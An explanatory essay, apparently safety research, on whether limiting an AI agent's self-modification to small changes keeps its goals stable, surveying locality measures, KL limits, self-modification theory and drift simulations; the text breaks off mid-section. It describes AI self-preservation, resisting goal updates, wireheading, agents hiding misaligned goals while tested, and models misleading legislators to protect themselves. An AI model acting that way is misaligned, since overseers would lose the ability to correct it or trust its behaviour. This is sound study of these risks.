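# Does limiting self-modification to local changes keep an agent's goals stable?

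## What counts as a local change, and what would it mean for goals to stay stable?

Self-modification is any change that an artificial agent makes, or causes, to whatever governs its later behaviour: the numbers inside its neural network, its stored memories, its standing instructions or its program code. An agent that rewrites itself many times may end up with different goals from the ones it started with. One proposed safeguard is to permit only local changes, meaning small or confined ones. A rule of this kind is already in use, though not to protect an agent's goals. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a programming agent that edits its own code under the instruction to make "exactly one focused behavioral intervention" and to alter as few components as the change needs. The instruction ties each edit to one hypothesis about how to improve the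 agent.

Suppose a company runs an assistant that answers staff questions by day and trains overnight on the day's conversations. The developers require that each night's training change the assistant only a little. They reason that if no single night changes it much, it should still have the same goals after a year. Whether that follows depends on what kind of change they measure, which version they compare against, and how anyone could tell what the assistant's goals were to begin with.

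### Five meanings of "local"

The assistant is a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, most of them in large tables called matrices. Training raises or lowers each weight slightly, in whichever direction would make the wanted output more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a trained model with new data, and the nightly update is a fine-tuning run.

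The simplest meaning of "local" is then a small change in weights. If we treat the full list of weights as the coordinates of a point, a change is local when the point moves no more than a set distance in one night.

A different restriction limits which weights can change, or in what pattern. The developers could freeze 99 per cent of the network and train the rest. Or they could use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced as a less resource-intensive substitute for full fine-tuning. LoRA keeps an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns an addition BA, so that an input x produces W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is far smaller than d or k. In GPT-3 a typical square matrix measures 12,288 by 12,288, about 151 million entries. At rank 4, B and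 A together have 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model, and afterwards the developers can add BA to W₀ and store the sum.

Changing few weights is different from making a low-rank change. A LoRA update has low rank, meaning that its changes follow a tightly coordinated pattern, but once merged it generally alters every entry of the matrix. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found the opposite combination in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, which compared published models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights stayed effectively unchanged, yet in the four models whose ranks they report, the updates had over 99 per cent of the maximum possible rank.

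One can also ignore the weights and limit the change in outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same possible outputs:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose yesterday's assistant answered a certain question "yes" half the time. If today's answers "yes" 60 per cent of the time, the divergence of today's distribution from yesterday's is 0.02; at 90 per cent it is 0.37. Swapping P and Q in the second case gives 0.51, so KL divergence is only loosely a distance, since a true distance is the same in both directions.

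In a fourth sense, a change is local if the trainer intends it to affect only one thing. For example, the training data might cover only a new expenses policy, but nothing in the training procedure keeps the change from affecting other behavior.

The last meaning comes from neuroscience and concerns the information a learning rule uses. Under psychologist Donald Hebb's rule, a connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends: Δw = ηxy, where x is the activity of the sending unit, y is that of the receiving unit and η is a small constant. The rule uses only information available at that connection. Ordinary neural-network training is not local in this sense, because the correction to each weight depends on errors at the output, which the procedure carries back through the layers in between.

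### Local in one sense, sweeping in another

A local change can damage a whole model if it alters "super weights", individual weights on which the model's performance depends. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set such weights to zero in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Four other models collapsed in the same way. In five more, the team chose the weights by magnitude alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect, so an engineer cannot rely on magnitude to find super weights.

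Their training experiment is more relevant to an assistant that learns overnight. The team trained only 4,096 super weights in the smaller OLMo-1B, and its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell from about 61 per cent to 26 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. Training only 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised it to 64 per cent. A rule that limits only how many weights change would allow both updates. The test measured ability, so the results do not show what either model was pursuing.

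A large change to a network's weights can also leave its behavior the same. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights, perhaps by a lot, but doesn't change the outputs at all.

Limits on outputs can also miss important changes, because they normally apply to an average. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand the assistant goes from answering "yes" 1 per cent of the time to 99 per cent, and that its answers to the others don't change. The average KL divergence is about 0.0045, less than a quarter of what it would be if the harmless-looking drift from 50 to 60 per cent happened on every prompt. A limit on the average could therefore allow the reversal even if the rare prompt is about whether to delete the audit logs. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a well-known reinforcement learning method,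 first states its limit as a stricter bound on the divergence in every situation the agent could meet. That bound is impractical to enforce, so the method caps the average instead. The two limits did about equally well in the paper's experiments, but those measured success at the task, which might not reveal a rare reversal.

Limiting training to a narrow subject guarantees the least, because some narrow training, including low-rank training, has shifted the values a model expresses far outside that subject. Hebb's rule uses only local information, but it doesn't limit how far a weight can change.

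### Measured from where?

"Only a little each night" is a step limit, which caps how much each modification may change the agent from its current state. A total limit caps how far the agent may ever be from a fixed earlier version, such as the assistant as its developers first approved it. If πₜ is the assistant after t nights and D is the developers' chosen measure of change, a step limit requires D(πₜ₊₁, πₜ) ≤ δ every night, and a total limit requires D(πₜ, π₀) ≤ Δ for every t. Over an open-ended run, a step limit does not guarantee a total limit, because permitted steps in the same direction add up.

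Both ideas appear in the training of current language models, often in the same algorithm, and are easy to confuse. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* measures each update from the policy just before it (a policy is the agent's rule for choosing outputs). But when developers train a model on human preferences, they almost always measure change from the initial fine-tuned model, as *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) describes how one training run uses both reference points. A frozen model is the fixed reference for the whole run, while the most recent policy generates the current batch and serves as the baseline for the next update.

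In this setting, both devices discourage large changes but don't strictly prevent them. The anchor is usually a penalty. Training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the frozen model, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any departure. To keep each step small, the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization) uses "clipping", which removes the incentive to move an output's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion. Rane and colleagues point out that clipping doesn't put a hard bound on the size of an update or on cumulative drift.

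An anchor can also move. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports long training runs in which scores dropped sharply, or stalled while the KL divergence spiked. Resetting the reference to a newer version of the model restored progress, but the penalty then no longer measured distance from where the run began. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, warns that refreshing the reference weakens the tie to the original model, and recommends a fixed reference with a stronger penalty or an earlier stop. Similarly, if the nightly assistant's developers re-approve each morning's version as the new baseline, they have a step limit, even if they call it something else.

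### Ability, behaviour and goals

In decision theory, a goal can be an explicit object: a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected number. Such an agent could read its own function before and after a rewrite, but a change in the numbers need not be a change of goal. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) explains that utility functions that differ only by a rescaling express the same preferences. For example, an agent that doubled every number and added three would make the same choices as before.

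A language model contains no separate file of this kind. Its trainers may have used a reward function, but that is part of the training setup, and the model can learn to pursue something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ran past it to the end, still playing competently. "Get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour while the coin stayed in its usual place, so no number of successful runs could have shown which one the agent had learned.

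For a neural network, a goal is what the agent consistently pursues or endorses across situations, and an observer has to infer it. Value drift is a change in an agent's goals that neither its earlier self nor its designers approved. The literature also uses such terms more broadly. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses "value drift" for any shift during training, wanted or not, in the stances a model expresses. *Technical Report* (2025) uses "goal drift" for an agent's departure from its instructed goal during a task, which can happen without retraining.

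If the nightly assistant starts to give worse help with expense claims, there are three quite different explanations, and each needs its own evidence.

A lower test score after a modification suggests that an agent has lost an ability, but the agent may still have the ability and not be using it fully. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by testing the parts of a task on their own. Models had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks whose heights they could measure only noisily, and they took a separate test of height estimation. The researchers used the separate results to calculate how well each model could have done, then scored its actual performance on a scale from 0 (random choice) to 1 (full use of its abilities). For example, if random choice gives 15 cm and full use of a model's abilities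 gives 18 cm, a model that builds a 16.5 cm tower scores 0.5. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task.

An agent's behaviour may change even if its abilities hold up. Asking the earlier and later versions the same questions is enough to check for this. Bhatia and colleagues asked 550 questions on contested topics and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. The model's performance on standard ability tests did not degrade. This is good evidence of changed behaviour but weaker evidence about goals, since a model can learn to answer more guardedly without adopting new goals.

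To show that an agent's goal has changed, the tests must include situations in which the old goal and a rival one call for different actions, and the agent must be able to carry out either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) includes this ability in its definition of goal misgeneralization. Abel and Ho describe a related test that psychologists use on animals. The experimenter moves the water in a maze and checks whether a rat, after minimal retraining, still goes to the old place. If it does, it is acting out of habit. Showing drift also requires running the same test on the earlier version of the agent, because an agent that keeps running to the right after the coin is moved may have had that goal all along.

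Even careful tests can be wrong. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for attributing goals to language model agents, and that an agent with misaligned goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals. Self-modification makes this problem worse. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, observe that a behavioural check covers the current policy, but what matters later is the learner that will produce the next policies. The assistant could therefore pass every test this morning even if a change made overnight had left it harder to correct.

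Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. A mouse's behaviour in a maze, for example, may fit wanting a particular piece of cheese, wanting any cheese, or wanting to end its hunger. A before-and-after comparison can still be useful, since it only requires running the same test twice, but the result depends heavily on how the goal is described. After a year of updates, an agent could still have the goal of "being helpful" but no longer have the goal of "giving staff accurate answers even when they dislike them". Whoever runs the test therefore has to choose the description beforehand.

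### A claim that evidence could refute

The same goes for "local". If a bad outcome is allowed to show that the change was not really local, no experiment can count against the proposal. So the hypothesis has to name its terms in advance:

> Suppose we fix a definition of "local", a maximum size for each self-modification under that definition, and a set of tests that distinguish the agent's original goal from rival goals. If every self-modification stays within the limit, the agent will still pursue its original goal on those tests after many modifications, except where its earlier self or its designers approved a change to that goal.

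One clear counterexample would refute the claim that local changes keep goals stable, for the chosen sense and limit. It would be a series of permitted modifications after which the agent consistently pursues a new goal that nobody approved, though it could still pursue the old one. Losing a skill or giving a single odd answer would not refute the claim. Showing that the limit works requires comparing the limited assistant with one that has learned as much without the limit, because an assistant that learns almost nothing will keep its goals under any rule.

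## Would an agent that can rewrite itself protect its own goals?

There would be no need to limit an agent's changes to itself if the agent had its own good reasons to keep its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the motives of advanced AI, argued that almost any sufficiently capable system would have such reasons. The argument assumes a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Rewriting its own software is an unusually important action because the effects, such as the benefits of a faster algorithm, last for the rest of the system's existence. If a rewrite changes the goal even subtly, the system will keep acting in ways that are worse by the standard of its current goal. For example, if an agent that loves books lets someone give it the goal of burning them, it will destroy the things it currently values.

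An agent can protect its goals without being attached to them. It only has to see that a successor with different goals would serve its current ones badly. It may therefore resist even a harmless-looking addition to its goals. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that would resist learning to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

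An agent might still agree to change its goals if the alternative is worse by its present standard. For example, a system that has run out of resources might accept payment for adopting some of a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. These changes aren't value drift, because the agent uses its present goals to decide on them.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that an agent can be rational about pursuing its goals without having to keep them. If an agent drops a goal on Monday and does nothing about it on Tuesday, it isn't neglecting any goal it has on Tuesday. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button.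 If she doesn't press it, she knowingly prevents the blue wall she still wants on the first day. Southan answers that Marian could foresee the unpainted wall and consider it irrelevant, since by then she will no longer have the goal of painting it blue.

The answer to the dispute depends on what Marian wants. She should press the button if she wants the wall to be blue, but she doesn't need to if she only wants to satisfy whatever goal she has at the time. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* used decision theory to study agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires, but not a guarantee that agents would preserve them.

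### Three ways to judge a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already worked out mathematically what follows from different ways of judging the future. In their model, an agent acts and receives an observation at each time step. A utility function u scores every possible history of actions and observations between 0 and 1. The agent adds up the scores it expects, multiplying by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for each step of delay:

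value = expected sum of γᵏ⁻ᵗ × u(history up to step k), for k = t, t+1, t+2, …

Every action has two parts, one of which, ăₜ, affects the outside world. In the policy modification model, the other part selects the policy that will choose the next action, so aₜ = (ăₜ, πₜ₊₁). In the utility modification model, it selects the next utility function, so aₜ = (ăₜ, uₜ₊₁), and the agent then follows the policy it considers best under that function. The agent can make any modification, however large, at any step, and self-modification itself neither adds to nor subtracts from its utility. Everitt and colleagues assess the result by u₁, the agent's initial utility function.

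The formula doesn't specify which utility function scores the future or which policy the agent expects its future self to follow. In the paper's example, an agent playing chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose the agent plays one game per step, scores 1 for a win and wins 60 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, a score of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so winning 60 per cent of games is worth 6. The agent can keep its utility function permanently or use the bug to rewrite it now. The rewrite would not affect the current game, but afterwards the agent would have no reason to prefer good moves. Suppose it would then win one game in ten.

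| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Current | Current | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Current | Future | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. It uses the bug because every position on the board will then get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to constant maximum utility is always optimal for such an agent. In the worst case, its only goal is then to survive and keep receiving those scores, and it might be hard to stop. This failure arises only when the agent can modify its utility function, because changing the policy alone doesn't affect how the agent scores outcomes.

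The ignorant agent scores the future by its current utility function, but when it predicts that future, it assumes it will keep its current policy however it modifies itself. It therefore sees no difference between the options and may rewrite itself by accident, in which case it will actually get 1.5.

The realistic agent predicts the consequences correctly and judges them by its current utility function. Rewriting gives it 0.6 from the current game and 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9 from all later ones, so it leaves the bug alone.

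For the realistic agent, the paper proves that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function, in the situations that actually arise. To see why, suppose the current policy is optimal and a potential successor would act worse after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation some probability, so the successor's expected value is lower than that of the original policy, and an optimal policy would not select it. Any successor it does select must therefore be optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to the next one.

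Self-modification is harmless when the agent anticipates its effects and judges them by its current utility function. The size of the change doesn't matter. A realistic agent could replace all its code with a faster program that plays equally well, but would refuse to change one line if that made it lose games. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A realistic agent would also protect a badly chosen goal as firmly as a good one. To address this, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes constructing goals that give an agent no incentive to resist updates.

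### When the reasoning is slightly wrong

No real agent always finds the best action or knows everything about its environment. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) kept the same model but introduced four imperfections. They measured damage at step t as the gap between the value the agent could still obtain from then on and the value it will obtain, judged by its original goals. They used this gap as a stand-in for misalignment, but it could be just as large for a successor that had become incompetent as for one with a new goal, so strictly speaking the results are about performance.

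A misaligned agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by up to ε for any history. If ε is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) = 0.2 out of a possible 10. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate a bad option by ε and underrate a good one by ε.

In this paper, an ignorant agent has inaccurate beliefs about its environment, whereas Everitt and colleagues use "ignorant" for an agent that overlooks the effects of self-modification. If the agent's probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01, it can lose about 1.65 out of 10, because prediction errors build up over the future it plans for. An impatient agent discounts the future more heavily than it should, and its loss depends on the gap between its discount factor and the correct one.

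None of these losses grows as the agent modifies itself. Each of the three agents still optimises perfectly according to its own slightly mistaken picture, so the theorem applies to that picture. The agent will not adopt a successor that looks worse by that picture, so the mistake stays the same size through every rewrite.

The fourth imperfection is much more dangerous. An ε-optimiser has correct knowledge, but its choices may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. Because of discounting, a loss of δ at step t counts today as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. The agent can therefore accept a chain of successors that will lose as much as

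δ = ε / γᵗ⁻¹

at step t, up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1 per cent of the maximum, the possible loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it is everything. Heavier discounting brings the date forward: with γ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 1 per cent of the new maximum, an agent could lose everything by step 8.

Tětek and colleagues give an example in which the worst case nearly happens. An agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and at each step it switches to the next policy in a fixed series. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the first 44 policies take the good action and all later ones take the bad action. Discounted to the first step, the total loss comes to 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. An agent that kept making its own decisions with the same small error would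 never fall more than 0.1 short at any point, but the self-modifying agent can, because it has passed its decisions to successors that only had to be good enough when judged from the first step.

If the designers care as little about the distant future as the discount factor implies, nothing has gone wrong. But they may have included the discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and then the loss matters to them. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't imply that every such agent would deteriorate this way. If an agent has several imperfections, the bounds add up, and any error in optimisation is enough to allow the exponential loss.

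### Drift without a decision to change

Both papers assume that the utility function already scores every possible history. An agent that formed its values in familiar situations may not have such a complete utility function. The podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022) discusses the general problem of extending a concept beyond the cases it came from. For instance, a system that can recognise hot dogs may have to classify a new combination of sausage and bread.

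The same difficulty arises with values. Suppose the nightly assistant aims to help staff, and the company then replaces half its employees with contractors. "Help employees" and "help whoever does the work" fitted all its past cases equally well, but they now require different behaviour. A reply to the online essay *Value drift threat models* argues that a rapid, permanent change of environment can make values drift in this way even if the agent never alters itself or builds a successor, at least until it is intelligent enough to foresee the danger.

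If last year's version would have treated contractors the same way, the assistant hasn't changed, and the new situation has only exposed an ambiguity that was already there, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But if the assistant decides that contractors don't count as staff, saves that decision in its memory and later relies on it to withhold safety information from them, it has modified itself without ever choosing to change its goal. The reply includes no experiment showing how often this happens.

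The essay itself describes a related weakness in goal preservation. An agent can deliberately protect only the goals it can identify, and it may not think of all of them when it designs a successor. For example, people who write moral philosophy often leave out fun, though they care about it in daily life. Each successor might also have a slightly different idea of what caring for humans means. Over many generations, the essay suggests, the traits that last would be the ones useful in almost any environment, such as seeking power. Omohundro accepts part of this, writing that a system's designers may have buried its goals implicitly in a complicated algorithm, so the system would first have to work out what they are. It could make a mistake at that step too.

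### What a limit could add

A perfect realistic agent already refuses harmful rewrites, so a limit on changes would only block useful ones. Omohundro expects a capable system to try to get around any such limit, perhaps by building a separate program to do the forbidden computation. The limit would therefore have to cover what the agent causes as well as what it edits directly. Limiting the size of each change would slow down a hedonistic agent, but the agent would still have an incentive to rewrite its goals, and the standard it uses to judge changes would shift with each step.

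A limit can help an ε-optimiser more, depending on the kind of limit. In the construction above, the agent switches from always taking the good action to always taking the bad one between steps 44 and 45. A step limit on outputs would forbid that. Suppose it allows the probability of the bad action to rise by at most one percentage point per step. The agent could still do nothing wrong until step 22, then raise the probability by one point at every step and reach certainty at step 122. The loss measured from the start is less than 0.1, so the agent may accept it. The step limit delays the complete loss by 77 steps. A total limit of ten percentage points, measured from the first version and applied in every situation, would keep the loss from any step onwards to at most 1 out of 10.

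Tětek and colleagues assume an agent that can modify itself without restriction, but they likewise note that an agent with limited powers might achieve almost the same result over a longer time.

A fixed ceiling also matters for an agent's ability to learn from correction. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines agents that accept an edit because it raises their utility on the evidence so far, for example by fitting past data better. Such an edit can also enlarge the family of models the agent could later become. If there is no fixed ceiling on that family's capacity (roughly, the variety of patterns its members can fit), the usual guarantees that learning from a finite sample will carry over to new cases no longer hold. Wang and colleagues conclude that a finite amount of correction may then fail to generalise. This result is about learning, and an agent could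 lose the ability to learn from correction without its goals changing. But its designers would then have trouble repairing any drift that did occur.

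## How far can many small changes carry an agent?

How far an agent can move under a limit on the size of each change depends on whether the changes go in the same direction. If each change moves it by e, on whatever scale its developers use, then T changes in the same direction move it by T × e, so a hundred changes of 0.1 move it by 10.

If an agent takes T steps of size e, each equally likely to go forwards or backwards, most of the movement cancels out. The square of the total displacement contains e² for each step, plus a product for every pair of different steps. Those products are negative as often as positive, so they average zero, leaving T × e². The typical distance is the square root of that, e√T. A hundred random steps of 0.1 therefore leave the agent about 1 from where it began.

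Random steps can also carry an agent any distance, given enough of them (10,000 would typically cover a distance of 10), and even a slight bias eventually outweighs chance. Suppose 55 per cent of the steps go forwards and 45 per cent go back, so the average step is 0.01 forwards. After 100 steps, the bias has contributed a distance of 1, about as much as chance has. After 10,000 steps, it has contributed 100, against about 10 from chance. The bias would be very hard to detect by inspecting a few individual steps.

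Some real training behaves like this biased walk. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. They saved the model at intervals and fitted a straight line to the path of each weight. For over 70 per cent of the weights, the line accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation (an R² above 0.7). When they trained the same model to imitate written answers instead, R² was mostly around 0.4. A line fitted to a purely random walk has an R² of about 0.44 on average, so the imitation result is no evidence of a shared direction, but the reinforcement learning result is well above that level. The team also extended the lines to predict later versions of the model, and these scored close to the versions that further training produced.

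Their explanation is that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a sound step in a failed solution counts as a mistake. These errors largely cancel over many examples, leaving a steady push towards whatever is common in successful answers. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) also describes nearly linear movement, along one main direction in each table of weights, but mentions other researchers who argue that the movement need not be linear. Whether the path is straight makes little difference to a limit on step size, since a curved path can also lead far from the starting point. This work tracked weights, outputs and test scores, so it shows that small updates can accumulate but not that goals changed.

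### Why limits on KL divergence don't add up

Suppose the agent answers a question with a number drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a variance of 1, and each modification moves the mean by 0.1. The KL divergence between two such distributions is d²/2, where d is the distance between their means. The KL divergence between the distributions before and after one modification is therefore 0.1²/2 = 0.005.

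A hundred steps in the same direction move the mean by 10, which gives a KL divergence of 10²/2 = 50. That is 10,000 times the divergence from a single step, because KL divergence grows with the square of the shift. If the steps are random, the squared shift averages 1, so the divergence averages 0.5, a hundred times that of a single step. The old and new bell curves share about 62 per cent of their area at a divergence of 0.5, but less than a millionth at 50.

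With a true distance, going from A to C directly is never longer than going through B. KL divergence breaks this rule, known as the triangle inequality. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out by how much for normal distributions whose means and variances can both change, in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*. Two small steps with a divergence of e each can end up about 4e from the start, and the excess is worse for larger steps, where two steps of 1 can reach 8.14.

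For other distributions, the divergence from the original agent has no upper limit. Suppose the original agent takes some action with a probability that starts with over 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. One modification raises that probability to one in a million, and a second raises it to one in a thousand. The first step has a divergence of 0.005 and the second about 0.006, but the divergence between the final agent and the original is about 5.

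When the changes are small and smooth, the square root of the KL divergence is a better guide, because it behaves roughly like a distance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that during training, the model's score for pleasing human raters rose roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the initial model. The paper's explanation is that a small change in the policy should change the reward proportionally, whereas the divergence grows with the square of the change.

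Suppose the nightly assistant's outputs behave like the bell curve, and its developers want a divergence of no more than 0.5 after a year. If they divide 0.5 by 365, they will allow about 0.0014 a night, but a year of steps in one direction could then produce a divergence of 182.5. To guarantee the yearly limit, they would have to divide 0.5 by 365 squared. That allows less than 0.000004 a night, so the assistant would learn very little.

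### A restoring pull

The arithmetic is different if something pulls the agent back. Suppose every step pushes the mean up by 0.1 but also takes away a tenth of whatever shift has built up so far:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 0.1 − 0.1xₜ

The pull is weak at first and strengthens as the shift grows. At x = 1, it removes exactly as much as the push adds. The shift after t steps is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which is 0.65 after ten steps and 0.99 after 44. With random steps, the typical shift also levels off, at about 0.23.

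| Steps of 0.1 | Shift after 100 steps | KL divergence from the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 10 | 50 | Keeps growing |
| Random | About 1 | 0.5 on average | Keeps growing |
| Same direction, with pull | 1 | 0.5 | Stays there |
| Random, with pull | About 0.23 | 0.03 on average | Stays there |

While the push continues, the agent settles where the push and pull balance, not at its starting point. A push twice as strong would double the shift and quadruple the divergence.

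The KL penalty that ties a language model to a frozen reference works in much the same way, as do some mechanisms that keep neurons near a set level of activity. In the bell-curve example, a penalty of β times the divergence is βx²/2. Its slope is βx, so it pulls harder the further the mean has moved. *Scaling Up RL* reported that in long training runs the penalty could dominate and the updates shrink, as one would expect near such a balance. The team therefore reset the reference.

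If the developers in the example reset the reference to the current version every 44 steps, the mean moves by 0.99 between resets. After ten rounds, the mean is 9.9 from the original and the KL divergence from the original is 49, although the mean was never more than 0.99 from the reference in use at the time.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, treat the accumulation of small changes as an advantage. They prove that a learner pulled strongly toward a reference model can approach the highest possible reward through local improvements if the reference is regularly reset to the current model. Without resets, the pull must be weak for the learner to improve enough, and a weak pull may act too late. In one case they construct, the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best answer. A standard algorithm then makes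 that answer exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising, and the fixed reference pulls back strongly only after this has happened. These results are about reward. For a developer who wants stable goals, the resets are a problem because they allow unlimited drift as well as steady improvement.

Developers who test an agent and retrain it when it fails also counteract drift, but only the drift their tests detect. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether an aligned AI would eventually become misaligned under many modifications, even if developers kept selecting for good results on fixed, unreliable tests. They simulated 10,000 agents that differed in how readily they drifted and how easily developers could catch them. The aligned share fell only with the logarithm of the number of selection steps, so going from 100 steps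 to 1,000 reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. Drift slowed because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When the starting population contained few slow drifters, however, much more misalignment built up before drift slowed.

The simulation assumes that modifications can produce misalignment that stays hidden. Clymer and colleagues question this because covert misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific condition, so random changes might be no more likely to produce it than to preserve alignment. They add that there may be many more ways to be covertly misaligned than aligned, but nobody has tested that. In their small experiment, which measured behaviour in invented scenarios rather than goals, models chose between giving honest advice about AI off-switches and misleading legislators to protect themselves. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model hardly drifted,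 while GPT-4o mini's answers got worse and then better again. They guess that the hypothesis is either inaccurate or not a problem.

### When a smooth drift flips a choice

Suppose the nightly assistant gives a priority of 0.6 to accurate answers and 0.4 to pleasing the person who asks. When it can't do both, it follows the higher priority. Each night, accuracy's priority falls by 0.01 and the other rises by 0.01. For nine nights, the assistant still chooses accuracy in every conflict. On the tenth the priorities tie at 0.5, and on the eleventh they are 0.49 and 0.51, so the assistant now chooses to please the person when it can't do both.

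The eleventh modification was no larger than the others. A test that recorded only the assistant's choices would have shown nothing wrong on the ninth night. The assistant was still able to give the accurate answer, so the reversal is value drift if it holds across situations and nobody approved it.

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses the same kind of jump in reinforcement learning. An agent's action values are the total future rewards it can expect from each action. Xu shows that if the reward function changes by at most δ, the best achievable action values change by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a change of 0.01 in the reward can move the values by at most 0.1. But the best action can change abruptly, because when two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best choice.

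Xu argues that near-ties are common for language models, since a question often has many acceptable answers, and that they help explain some sudden changes in behaviour after training. That explanation goes beyond the theorem, which concerns the best policy for a given reward. A trained model only approximates that policy, so its behaviour may change more gradually.

An agent can avoid the jump by choosing at random but favouring the higher priority. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward. Under one such rule, the assistant in the example would choose accuracy 88 per cent of the time at first, 73 per cent after five nights, 50 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. Its developers could then notice the trend before the reversal. But the assistant would make the wrong choice 12 per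 cent of the time from the first day, and its priorities would drift exactly as before.

Limiting each priority's total movement to less than 0.1 would prevent this particular reversal, but the priorities in other choices may be much closer together. If the assistant faces 1,000 kinds of conflict, and the gaps between its priorities in them range evenly from 0 to 1, moving both priorities in every pair by the same 0.01 in a single night could reverse about 20 of them.

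### When the standard moves as well

In these examples the agent doesn't control how far it moves. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that approves each of its modifications using a standard that earlier modifications have changed. The post's title comes from Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. A Schelling point is a natural place to stop, and an agent on a slippery slope might choose one in advance as a fence.

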